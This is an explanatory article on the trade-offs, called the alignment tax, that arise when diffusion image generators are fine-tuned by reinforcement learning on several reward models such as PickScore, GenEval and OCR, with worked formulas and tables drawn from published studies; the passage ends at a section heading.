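# The alignment tax when image generators are trained on several reward models at once

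## What does "alignment tax" mean for an image model?

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written prompt. Developers first train a base model on a very large collection of captioned images, then fine-tune it, which means training it further towards a narrower goal. Since 2023, much of this fine-tuning has used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates images, a second program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring images more likely.

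That second program is a reward model. PickScore, one of the most common, is a neural network trained on a large set of human choices between images made from the same prompt. GenEval runs an object detector on the image and checks whether the objects and their number, colours and positions match the prompt. Another reward, usually labelled OCR (optical character recognition), reads the text in the image and counts the errors. If the prompt asks for a sign with the word OPEN and the image shows OPFN, one character in four is wrong and the score is 0.75.

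Each reward model covers only part of what people want from a picture, so developers increasingly train on several. But gains on one score often come with losses on another. Researchers call this loss an alignment tax, where "alignment" means fitting an AI system's behaviour to what people want. However, they use the term for two different kinds of loss, which has led two research groups to seemingly opposite conclusions about whether training on several rewards together reduces the tax or causes it.

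### How a model turns noise into an image

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in small steps. In training, the developers add random noise to real images and teach a neural network to reverse the process. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise, written $x_T$, and produces a slightly cleaner version at each of $T$ steps, ending with the finished image $x_0$. At every step, the network predicts the average of the next version, and the sampler (the routine that runs the steps) randomly draws that version from a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution around the average.

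Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 belong to a newer family that uses flow matching. Here $x_0$ is a real image, $x_1$ is noise, and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. A point part of the way between them is

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1 ,$$

and the network $v_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, learns to predict the direction from image to noise for a prompt $c$ by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert (x_1 - x_0) - v_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2\,\right].$$

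The sampler generates an image by starting from noise and following the predicted direction backwards. Only the starting noise is random, so the same prompt and starting noise always give the same image.

Reinforcement learning suits problems such as games, where a player makes many moves and learns the result only at the end. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) puts image generation in that form. The state at each step is the prompt, the step number and the half-finished image, $s_t = (c, t, x_t)$. The action is the next, cleaner version, $a_t = x_{t-1}$. The policy, the rule that assigns probabilities to actions, is the model itself, $p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)$. The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it equals the reward model's score $r(x_0, c)$.

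The method splits image generation into steps because nobody can compute exactly how likely a diffusion model is to produce a given finished image. Each step is a Gaussian whose probability is easy to compute, and reinforcement learning needs these probabilities in order to raise some and lower others. The method treats the reward as a black box, so any program that returns a number will do. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, credits Black and colleagues with the first systematic version of the idea, although Black and colleagues point to an earlier method by Fan and Lee that had the narrower aim of matching a data distribution. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*, by Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), still describes the field in these terms.

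A flow-matching model does not fit the scheme as it stands, because a sampler without chance has no variety to learn from and no convenient step probabilities to adjust. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, supplied both by replacing the fixed path with a random one:

$$\mathrm{d}x_t = \left[\, v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\bigl(x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta\bigr)\right]\mathrm{d}t + \sigma_t\,\mathrm{d}w .$$

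The last term is fresh noise of strength $\sigma_t$. The expression in round brackets is the model's estimate of the noise in the image (substituting $x_1 - x_0$ for $v_\theta$ reduces it to $x_1$), so the middle term removes a little extra predicted noise to make room for the fresh noise. Liu and colleagues prove that the distribution of images at every noise level is the same as under the original sampler, but one starting point can now lead to many different images.

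### One GRPO update

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) began as a method for language models. Older methods such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) usually train a second network to estimate the expected reward. Ma and colleagues explain that GRPO drops that network and compares several outputs for the same prompt.

The algorithm takes a prompt and generates a group of $G$ images. Liu and colleagues use 24, and give each only 10 denoising steps where they use 40 for final images. The training images look worse as a result, but this does little harm, because the algorithm needs only to know which of them are better than the others. The reward model scores each finished image, and the algorithm turns the scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$ into advantages:

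$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)} .$$

Suppose four images score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.22, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The update makes the steps behind the last two images more likely and the steps behind the first two less likely. Every denoising step of an image gets the same advantage, as *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points out, so the method cannot identify which steps raised or lowered the score.

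Next comes a check on how far the model has already moved. For each step of each image the algorithm computes the ratio

$$\rho_{i,t}(\theta) = \frac{p_\theta(x^i_{t-1} \mid x^i_t, c)}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(x^i_{t-1} \mid x^i_t, c)} ,$$

where $\theta_{\text{old}}$ are the parameters that generated the images. A ratio of 1.1 means that the current model gives that step 10 per cent more probability than the old one did. The algorithm then adjusts $\theta$ to increase

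$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\Bigl(\min\bigl(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\bigr) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Bigr)\right].$$

The clip function holds the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. For an image with a positive advantage, the objective stops rising once the ratio passes the upper limit; for a negative advantage, it stops rising once the ratio falls below the lower one. This limits how far a single batch can move the model. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2024) uses the same clipping and sets $\varepsilon$ to just 0.0001. If the algorithm makes only one update per batch of images, the ratio is exactly 1, so clipping has no effect and GRPO reduces to an ordinary policy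 gradient with a penalty, as *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) explains.

The penalty is the last term. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy of the model, usually from before reinforcement learning began, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the current model's steps have drifted from the copy's. Both distributions are Gaussians with the same spread, so the divergence depends only on the distance between their centres $\mu$:

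$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\lVert \mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t} ,$$

with $\Delta t$ the length of the step. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull back towards the reference. Liu and colleagues used 0.04 when training on GenEval or on text and 0.01 for PickScore. Zhang and colleagues guard against over-optimisation differently, by mixing in some ordinary training on captioned images.

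The denominator of the advantage sometimes differs between published formulas and working code. The formulas in Liu et al. and Ma et al. use the standard deviation of the group. But Lee, Kim and Choi (2026), in *CANDOR*, report that the Flow-GRPO implementation divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which covers many prompts. Zhang et al. subtract the batch mean as well, because keeping separate statistics for each of millions of prompts is impractical.

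The choice of which spread to divide by determines which prompts influence training most. Suppose one prompt's two images score 0.49 and 0.51, and another's score 0.1 and 0.9. Dividing by each pair's own spread gives advantages of −1 and 1 for both prompts, so a tiny difference counts as much as a large one. Dividing by the spread of all four scores gives about ±0.04 for the first pair and ±1.41 for the second. When there are several rewards whose scores vary by different amounts, this choice can also affect how much each reward counts.

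### Several scores at once

Everything so far assumes one score per image. The simplest way to combine several scores into one is a weighted sum, $R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots$, with fixed weights. Suppose one image scores 0.9 for beauty and 0.2 for legible text, and another scores 0.6 on both. With weights of 0.5 each, the second image wins by 0.60 to 0.55. With weights of 0.7 for beauty and 0.3 for text, the first wins by 0.69 to 0.60. The developer therefore has to decide how much each quality matters before training starts.

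Joint training, which means fine-tuning one model on several rewards in the same run, does not strictly need such a sum. Zhang and colleagues give each reward its own prompts and update the model for one reward after another, so each image gets a score only from the reward for its own task. *MapReduce LoRA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes one baseline in which each set of prompts has its own reward, and another in which an image made from a GenEval prompt gets the average of its GenEval and PickScore scores. When rewards have separate prompts, the share of prompts that goes to each reward has much the same effect as a weight.

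A weighted sum of rewards is awkward for comparing finished models, since different weights can reverse the ranking. Researchers therefore often ask whether one model dominates another, meaning that it is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, called specialists here, on one reward each. The base model scored 0.68 on GenEval and 21.78 on PickScore. The GenEval specialist scored 0.93 and 21.85, and the PickScore specialist scored 0.76 and 23.36, so both dominate the base model on these two rewards. Neither specialist dominates the other, because each scores higher on the reward it was trained on.

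The Pareto front is the set of results that no other available result dominates. If those three models were the only ones, the two specialists would make up the front and the base model would lie behind it. A front drawn from experiments contains only models that somebody has already trained, so a better method can produce a model that dominates points on it.

Maximizing a weighted sum of rewards with positive weights always gives a point on the front, but some points on the front can't be reached this way. Suppose three models score (0.9, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.9) on two rewards. None dominates another, yet no choice of weights ranks the second model first. With equal weights, it scores 0.50 and the other two score 0.55, and any shift in the weights raises the score of one of those two.

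Many of these experiments leave the original weights of the image model alone. They use LoRA, low-rank adaptation, which freezes a large weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction beside it:

$$W' = W + BA .$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with $r$ much smaller than $d$ or $k$. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix holds a million numbers; with $r = 32$, the value Liu and colleagues use, the two factors together hold 64,000. After training, developers can add $BA$ into $W$, and the model runs as before. They can also keep the corrections separate and mix those of several specialists. Chen and colleagues mixed the GenEval and PickScore corrections equally and got a model that scores 0.85 on GenEval and 22.55 on PickScore. Neither specialist beats it on both scores. Their own method repeats such mixing over several rounds.

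### One term, two comparisons

The term "alignment tax" came to image models from research on language models. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described a general concern that aligned models may be weaker than unaligned ones. In a passage headed "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses", they tested a mild case by putting 14 sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant before each task and measuring whether performance dropped. On two tests of Python programming, small models did worse with this prompt, while the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, did better. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, performance dropped slightly, by an amount that hardly depended on model size. They warned that more intensive interventions might still reduce performance.

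In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 by reinforcement learning on a reward model of human preferences. The resulting model, InstructGPT, did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests of reading comprehension, commonsense completion and translation from French. The researchers called this drop an example of an alignment tax. They greatly reduced it by mixing updates on the original pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, without losing the gains in human preference.

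At Pinterest, Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to Stable Diffusion 2, using rewards for human preference, the presence of the requested objects, and diversity of skin tone among the people depicted. Training for human preference alone made the images less diverse, and training for diversity alone lowered the human preference score. Zhang and colleagues likened this to the tax in language models, citing both earlier papers, but the meaning is slightly different. In the language-model work, alignment reduced general ability, while at Pinterest, training for one quality people want reduced another.

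They trained on all three rewards together and reported that this reduced the tax. A year later, Chen and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Adobe wrote in their abstract that jointly optimising several rewards "often incurs an alignment tax".

The two claims use different yardsticks. Write $S_j(M)$ for the score of model $M$ on measure $j$, with higher scores better. Let $M_0$ be the base model, $M_i$ the specialist for reward $i$, and $M_J$ the jointly trained model. In the first sense of the term, training on one reward lowers a score that was not part of the training:

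$$S_j(M_0) - S_j(M_i) > 0 \quad (j \neq i).$$

In the second sense, the jointly trained model falls short of a specialist on the specialist's own reward:

$$S_i(M_i) - S_i(M_J) > 0 .$$

Joint training tends to reduce the first cost because it includes the neglected measure in the training. It also makes the second possible, since that cost can arise only when one model has to serve several rewards. The Pinterest model showed both effects, beating the base model on all three measures but trailing each specialist on that specialist's own measure. Chen and colleagues' PickScore results follow the same pattern. When they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium jointly with separate prompts for each reward, PickScore rose from 21.78 to 22.07, a modest gain over the base model but far short of the specialist's 23.36.

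In their introduction, Chen and colleagues describe losses on unoptimised measures and competing gradients in joint training as "two manifestations of the alignment tax". They also give a shorter definition, improving one dimension while degrading others. This fits their own joint runs less well, because it suggests that a trained score ends up below its starting point, whereas the cost in these runs was mostly missed gains. Their main comparison includes four plain joint runs, two on each of two base models, all with the same three rewards. Of the twelve trained scores, only GenEval in one run on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium fell, from 0.68 to 0.67, a difference that a test of 553 prompts can hardly detect.

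Joint training can still worsen measures outside the chosen set, because it doesn't directly protect them. When Chen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev jointly with separate prompts, all three scores used in training rose, but the score from VILA, a predictor of aesthetic quality that they used only for evaluation, fell from 6.63 to 6.51.

The second kind of tax is harder to interpret because it is measured against the specialists. Part of a specialist's score may come from reward hacking, meaning changes that raise the reward model's score without improving the picture for people. A joint model that lacks those changes has lost nothing of value. Even where the specialists' gains are real, a single model may not be able to match all of them. In that case the joint model may already lie on the Pareto front, and the shortfall is a true trade-off between rewards. Or training may have stopped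 short of the front, and a better method could recover some of the missing gain without lowering any other reward. The size of the gap alone does not show which explanation is right.

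## What happens to other scores when one reward is optimised?

The alignment tax of joint training depends first on how the rewards affect one another. A developer can test this by training a separate model on each reward and scoring its images with all the other rewards. If training for human preference also makes lettering clearer, one model can serve both rewards with little loss on either. But the developer will have to manage a conflict in the joint run if training for beauty weakens fidelity to the prompt.

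### What goes into each reward model

Many rewards build on CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned images from the web. CLIP turns an image and a text into two vectors, or lists of numbers, and its training pulled the vectors of an image and its caption close together. The CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between the image's vector and the prompt's vector. It measures how well the image matches the prompt, and it was built without human ratings of images.

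Aesthetic predictors score images without using the prompt. The LAION aesthetic predictor, for example, is a small network that takes CLIP's image vector as input. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports that it was trained on 176,000 human ratings from 1 to 10, where images rated 10 count as works of art.

Like PickScore, HPS (Human Preference Score), ImageReward and MPS (Multi-dimensional Preference Score) learn from people's preferences between images. The usual recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into a probability that a person prefers image A to image B:

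$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} .$$

Training adjusts a reward model until it gives high probabilities to the images that people chose. If one image scores 1 point higher than another, its predicted chance of being chosen is 73 per cent, and a 2-point difference raises this to 88 per cent. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score of 22 means little by itself. These models receive the prompt as well as the image, but they combine how well the image matches the prompt and how good it looks into a single score.

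GenEval and OCR score images using rules. When a prompt asks for $N_{\text{ref}}$ objects and the detector finds $N_{\text{gen}}$, Liu and colleagues set the training reward to $1 - |N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|/N_{\text{ref}}$, so an image with three dogs instead of four earns 0.75. For prompts that specify colours or positions, an image earns part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest if the colour or position is also right.

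| Reward | Main ingredients | Learns from human judgements of images? | Uses the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | CLIP and 176,000 ratings | Yes | No |
| VILA | Users' comments on images | Yes | No |
| PickScore | CLIP and choices between two images | Yes | Yes |
| HPS, version 2 | CLIP and 798,090 choices over 433,760 pairs | Yes | Yes |
| ImageReward | BLIP, another image-and-text model, and human preferences | Yes | Yes |
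| MPS | Preferences along several dimensions | Yes | Yes |
| CLIP score | Captioned images | No | Yes |
| VQAScore | The probability that a question-answering model says yes when asked if the image shows the prompt | No | Yes |
| GenEval | An object detector and rules | No | Yes |
| OCR | A text reader and a count of wrong characters | No | Only the words to be written |

### How often do they predict human choices?

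In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four rewards on pairs of images where the preferred image was known. CLIP picked the preferred image 60.3 per cent of the time, HPS 72.9, ICT 87.6 and HP 88.5, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers call ICT and HP "strong" rewards and the other two "weak".

ICT and HP come from *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by much the same team. It argues that CLIP and models derived from it score richly detailed images too low. ICT (Image-Contained-Text) is a retrained CLIP that is meant to give the maximum score once an image contains what the prompt describes, so that extra detail doesn't lower the score. HP (High-Preference) is computed from the image alone.

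Human voters settled only a third of the comparisons behind the accuracy figures. The test uses sets of three images. Two come from the Pick-a-Pic dataset, in which a person chose one over the other. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large generated the third from a prompt that a language model had rewritten in more detail. The team ranked this third image above the other two by rule.

| Reward | Human choice between two images (%) | Third image over the chosen one (%) | Third image over the rejected one (%) | Published average (%) |
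|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3 | 52.8 | 63.8 | 60.3 |
| HPS | 67.0 | 71.6 | 80.0 | 72.9 |
| PickScore | 74.8 | 75.4 | 86.9 | 79.0 |
| ICT | 64.7 | 100 | 100 | 87.6 |
| HP | 65.0 | 100 | 100 | 88.5 |

ICT and HP predict people's choices about as well as plain CLIP and slightly worse than HPS. Their lead comes entirely from the pairs ranked by rule, and they were trained on triplets of the same kind. Experts checked 1,000 samples from the new dataset and found that 95 per cent of the images met its requirements, but this doesn't show that people prefer them. PickScore does best on the human votes but still gets one in four wrong, despite the advantage that its training data also came from Pick-a-Pic.

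### Training on one reward, scoring on six

Chen and colleagues trained three specialists from each of two base models. They scored all six specialists on the three training rewards and on three metrics that were not used in training.

| Base model | Trained on | GenEval | PickScore | OCR | VQAScore | MPS | VILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | nothing further | 0.68 | 21.784 | 0.601 | 0.861 | 11.68 | 6.034 |
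| | GenEval | 0.93 | 21.852 | 0.654 | 0.879 | 11.81 | 6.101 |
| | PickScore | 0.76 | 23.359 | 0.716 | 0.880 | 12.66 | 6.755 |
| | OCR | 0.68 | 21.800 | 0.934 | 0.863 | 11.75 | 6.014 |
| FLUX.1-dev | nothing further | 0.67 | 22.006 | 0.573 | 0.830 | 12.37 | 6.629 |
| | GenEval | 0.90 | 22.057 | 0.692 | 0.854 | 12.45 | 6.661 |
| | PickScore | 0.70 | 23.566 | 0.723 | 0.875 | 12.76 | 5.514 |
| | OCR | 0.68 | 21.997 | 0.971 | 0.841 | 12.32 | 6.591 |

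Optimising one reward usually raised the other scores too. There are 36 comparisons with the base models, excluding each specialist's own reward and including VQAScore on a second set of prompts. The score rose in 30, fell in five and stayed the same in one.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, training on PickScore raised GenEval from 0.68 to 0.76 and OCR from 0.601 to 0.716, about a third of the gains from training on each of those rewards directly. Training on GenEval or OCR raised PickScore by only 0.07 and 0.02 respectively, compared with 1.58 from training on PickScore itself. A likely reason is that PickScore reflects more aspects of an image. People comparing two pictures tend to reject the one with a missing object or garbled lettering, so a model can raise PickScore partly by fixing such faults, but correct spelling does much less to make a picture attractive.

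Four of the five drops in score were 0.05 points or less. The fifth was on FLUX.1-dev, where training on PickScore cut VILA from 6.629 to 5.514, but the same reward raised VILA from 6.034 to 6.755 on the other base model.

The base model may not explain the different results, because the two runs also differed in other ways. The PickScore run on Stable Diffusion had a penalty of 0.01 for drifting from the reference model, and the run on FLUX.1-dev had none. The FLUX.1-dev run also used a LoRA of twice the rank, applied it to more layers, and stopped after 1,250 steps instead of 4,500. Of the held-out metrics, MPS rose from 12.37 to 12.76 while VILA fell. Both changes may be real, since VILA measures only the look of an image, whereas MPS covers broader preferences.

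A second set of specialists helps distinguish between these explanations. In *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2026) retrained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the same three rewards, with drift penalties a hundred times weaker than Chen and colleagues used on that model. They scored the images on DrawBench, a varied set of prompts, using an aesthetic score and DeQA, a model that rates image quality.

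| Trained on | Aesthetic score | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing further | 5.380 | 3.829 | 0.604 | 21.95 |
| GenEval | 5.223 | 3.861 | 0.879 | 22.20 |
| OCR | 5.091 | 3.459 | 0.691 | 21.91 |
| PickScore | 6.231 | 3.966 | 1.388 | 24.10 |

In Tong and colleagues' experiment, PickScore training raised every quality and preference score they measured, despite a penalty of only 0.0001. A weak penalty alone therefore doesn't make PickScore training harm an image's looks, at least on this base model, though they did not measure VILA. OCR training lowered the aesthetic score and DeQA under all four training algorithms they compared, so the loss probably comes from the reward rather than from any one algorithm. Chen and colleagues' OCR specialist, trained with the stronger penalty, lost only 0.02 on VILA. The metrics differ, but the contrast suggests that holding the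 model near its starting point keeps such losses small.

An overall score can also rise while one of its components falls. Training on PickScore raised the overall GenEval score of both Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev, but the counting score rose from 0.55 to 0.76 on Stable Diffusion and fell from 0.71 to 0.61 on FLUX. Only some of GenEval's prompts test counting, so chance may explain part of the difference.

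### Why a reward that ignores the prompt can weaken fidelity

An aesthetic predictor gives an image the same score $r(x)$ whatever the prompt $c$ was. With nothing else to restrain it, training would favour the single highest-scoring image for every prompt. The drift penalty stops this from happening at once. If training maximises the average reward less this penalty, with weight $\beta$, the ideal result is

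$$p^*(x \mid c) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\, e^{r(x)/\beta} .$$

The first factor still depends on the prompt, but the second depends only on the aesthetic score. Suppose the prompt is "a grey filing cabinet". The base model draws the cabinet nine times in ten, with an aesthetic score of 5, and a sunlit office with no cabinet one time in ten, with a score of 7. The share of images with a cabinet falls from 90 per cent to 55 per cent at $\beta = 1$ and to 14 per cent at $\beta = 0.5$, while the average aesthetic score rises in both cases.

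Prabhudesai and colleagues' AlignProp had no such penalty. It calculates how each pixel affects the reward and passes this back through the denoising steps to the model's parameters, which is much faster than trial and error. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the LAION aesthetic predictor, using the names of 50 animals as prompts. In an appendix, they warn that rewards of this kind ignore the text and come from fairly small datasets, so raising the score past a certain level can make images match their prompts less closely. They therefore stopped training at the seventh epoch. Early stopping limits the damage but doesn't remove its cause, and someone has to decide how much fidelity to give up.

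*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) uses the term "semantic collapse" for over-optimised images whose content is no longer recognisable. It checks for this with rewards that score images against the prompt, such as ImageReward and PickScore.

A reward model that ignores the prompt can cause this loss, but doesn't always. HP also judges the image alone, yet when Ba and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on it in 2026, the average CLIP score rose from 0.337 to 0.354 and PickScore from 22.74 to 22.77. The higher scores come from the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training), so they too benefit from a form of early stopping.

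### CLIP against the preference models

A reward that mainly measures how well an image matches its prompt can cause the opposite problem. In the same 2026 paper, Ba and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on the CLIP score alone and tracked four rewards over 400 steps.

| Change from the base model | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | +0.03% | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
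| ICT | 0.00% | +0.26% | +4.45% | +6.16% |
| HPS | 0.00% | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
| HP | 0.00% | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

By the end, the two measures of text matching had risen and the two preference measures had fallen. At step 200, though, the model had gained 3.4 per cent on CLIP and lost almost nothing. Between steps 300 and 400, it gained another 0.7 points on CLIP and lost 3.4 on HP. Rewards can improve together while a model is far from the Pareto front, and the trade-off becomes steep only close to the front.

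The team's 2025 paper suggests why CLIP and human taste part ways. Let $I(v)$ be the information in an image, $I(t)$ the information in the text, and $I(v;t)$ the information they share. Ba and colleagues approximate the CLIP score as

$$\text{CLIP}(v,t) \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\, I(v)}} .$$

If a text has 4 units of information and an image has 9, and they share 3, the score is $3/\sqrt{4 \times 9} = 0.5$. If added texture, background and lighting bring the image to 16 units and the shared information to 3.2, the score drops to $3.2/\sqrt{4 \times 16} = 0.4$, although the image matches the text slightly better. The formula is an analogy, since CLIP doesn't compute information in this sense, but one test is consistent with it. When Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo was given longer and more detailed versions of the same prompts, the CLIP score fell from 0.340 to 0.326 while the aesthetic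 score rose from 6.56 to 6.78.

Other CLIP-only runs show that the effect on other scores depends heavily on when training stops. The best checkpoint in the 2026 paper's main comparison had a higher average HPS than the base model (0.292 against 0.286), the opposite of the result at step 400. In the 2025 paper, CLIP training reduced GenEval from 0.69 to 0.13, and the results table marks the run as a crash. CLIP and the preference models therefore do conflict, but a short CLIP run may not show it.

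*Soft-Di[M]O* (2025) tested single rewards on a very different generator, which makes an image in one step. Training on CLIP improved GenEval and left HPS unchanged. Training on HPS, ImageReward or PickScore raised HPS and helped GenEval slightly, but worsened FID, a measure of how far a collection of generated images differs from a collection of real ones. From a starting value of 24.2, FID improved to 20.7 with CLIP and worsened to between 33 and 39 with the three preference rewards. FID worsens when images lose variety as well as when they lose realism, so the higher values may be related to the fall in diversity that the Pinterest researchers saw when they trained for preference alone.

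### Do preference rewards help or harm fidelity?

Studies disagree most about whether preference and prompt-fidelity scores rise together. Chen and colleagues' models trained only on PickScore improved on both GenEval and VQAScore, whichever base model they started from. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) found no such improvement on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which Chen and colleagues also used. It measured fidelity with a checklist for each prompt, in which some questions depend on the answers to others. It trained the model separately on three rewards for 1,000 steps each: PickScore, HPSv3 (a newer version of HPS) and the checklist itself. Training on either preference reward left the checklist score flat or lower. Training on the checklist raised the checklist score by 8 per cent but did not raise either preference score.

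The choice of measure probably explains much of the gap. GenEval uses short prompts that ask for a few objects, and the base model got about a third of them wrong, often in ways that anyone comparing two pictures would notice. A detailed checklist also catches small omissions that an attractive image can make up for in a single overall score. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives that explanation for its own results. In separate runs, the researchers trained on PickScore and on a reward called Arena-RM, and compared the images with the base model's as training went on. In both runs, the win rate for faithfulness to the prompt fell below 50 per cent and kept falling, while aesthetics held up in the Arena-RM run. Neither reward reliably improved the images overall.

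Training on another reward doesn't always raise the GenEval score. In 2025 experiments by Ba and colleagues on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, PickScore training lowered it from 0.69 to 0.66, mostly because of colour errors, while HPS training left it at 0.69 and ImageReward training raised it to 0.70. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a clearer drop in compositional correctness from HPS training.

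Training on one reward seems to reliably improve certain other scores. PickScore training improved text legibility and MPS on both of Chen and colleagues' base models, and GenEval training improved text legibility and VQAScore on both. Training on one preference model mostly raises the scores from others. The exceptions are small; for example, HPS training slightly lowered PickScore on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo in both of Ba and colleagues' papers. The clearest conflicts are between CLIP and the preference models late in training, between OCR and the look of the image when the drift penalty is weak, and between preference rewards and detailed tests of fidelity.

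Chen and colleagues' grid is also the best evidence on whether the pattern carries over to another base model. They measured 18 side effects on each of two base models, and 14 went in the same direction on both. Three of the four exceptions were changes of less than 0.1 in the scores of the OCR specialists. The fourth was the effect on VILA of optimising PickScore, which was the largest loss in the grid. In that comparison, the drift penalty changed along with the base model.

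## How is the cost of joint optimisation measured?

Measuring what joint training costs takes three kinds of model: the base model, a specialist for each reward, and a joint model trained on all the rewards at once. The shortfall defined earlier, $S_i(M_i) - S_i(M_J)$, is hard to compare between rewards because their scales differ. Falling short by 0.2 would be a disaster on GenEval, where scores run from 0 to 1, but a small matter on PickScore, where training can add more than 1.5 points. Dividing the joint model's improvement by the specialist's puts every reward on the same scale:

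$$\text{retained gain}_i = \frac{S_i(M_J) - S_i(M_0)}{S_i(M_i) - S_i(M_0)} .$$

Retained gain is 0 per cent when the joint model scores the same as the base model and 100 per cent when it matches the specialist. A negative value means that joint training lowered the score. The papers discussed here do not report retained gain, so the figures below are calculated from the scores in their tables.

### The Pinterest experiment

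Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on three rewards, each with its own prompts. For human preference, they used ImageReward and 1.5 million prompts written by real users. For composition, they built over a million prompts that pair two objects, such as an apple next to an avocado. The reward is an object detector's average confidence in detecting the two objects, so it doesn't measure whether the apple is next to the avocado.

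The third reward applies to a set of images. The model makes 16 images for each prompt, and a classifier sorts the people in them into four skin tones. If $p_a$ is the share of images with tone $a$, the statistical parity score is

$$\sqrt{\sum_{a=1}^{4}\left(p_a - \tfrac{1}{4}\right)^2} .$$

Lower scores are better, and four images of each tone give 0. A split of 12, 2, 1 and 1 gives 0.58, and 11, 3, 1 and 1 gives 0.52.

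| Model | ImageReward | Object detection | Statistical parity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.273 | 0.098 | 0.567 |
| Preference specialist | 0.783 | 0.114 | 0.659 |
| Composition specialist | 0.304 | 0.226 | 0.575 |
| Skin-tone specialist | 0.093 | 0.076 | 0.479 |
| Joint model | 0.701 | 0.182 | 0.499 |
| Retained gain of the joint model | 84% | 66% | 77% |

On ImageReward, for example, the joint model gained 0.428, or 84 per cent of the specialist's 0.510. The figure for skin tone was 77 per cent, but the specialist's own improvement there was modest, since even its images were far from an even mix of skin tones.

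Zhang and colleagues instead write that the joint model achieves over 80 per cent of the specialists' performance on all three metrics. This is correct for raw scores, where the ratios are 90 per cent for ImageReward, 81 per cent for object detection and 96 per cent for parity (inverted, because lower is better). But by the same calculation, the base model reaches 84 per cent on parity without any fine-tuning.

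Ratios of raw scores also depend on where the scale's zero lies. Only differences between ImageReward scores are meaningful, so adding 1 to every score would not change ImageReward's preferences between images, but it would raise the joint model's score from 90 to 95 per cent of the specialist's. The retained gain would stay at 84 per cent because the added constant cancels out of the differences used to calculate it.

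The formula can also measure side effects if another specialist replaces the joint model. The preference specialist worsened parity by 0.092, while the skin-tone specialist improved it by 0.088, so the preference specialist's value on parity is −105 per cent. Joint training raised this to +77 per cent but lost 16 per cent of the gain in ImageReward. The alignment tax in its first sense, damage to a neglected measure, was therefore much larger here than the joint model's shortfall.

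### Two joint runs on two newer models

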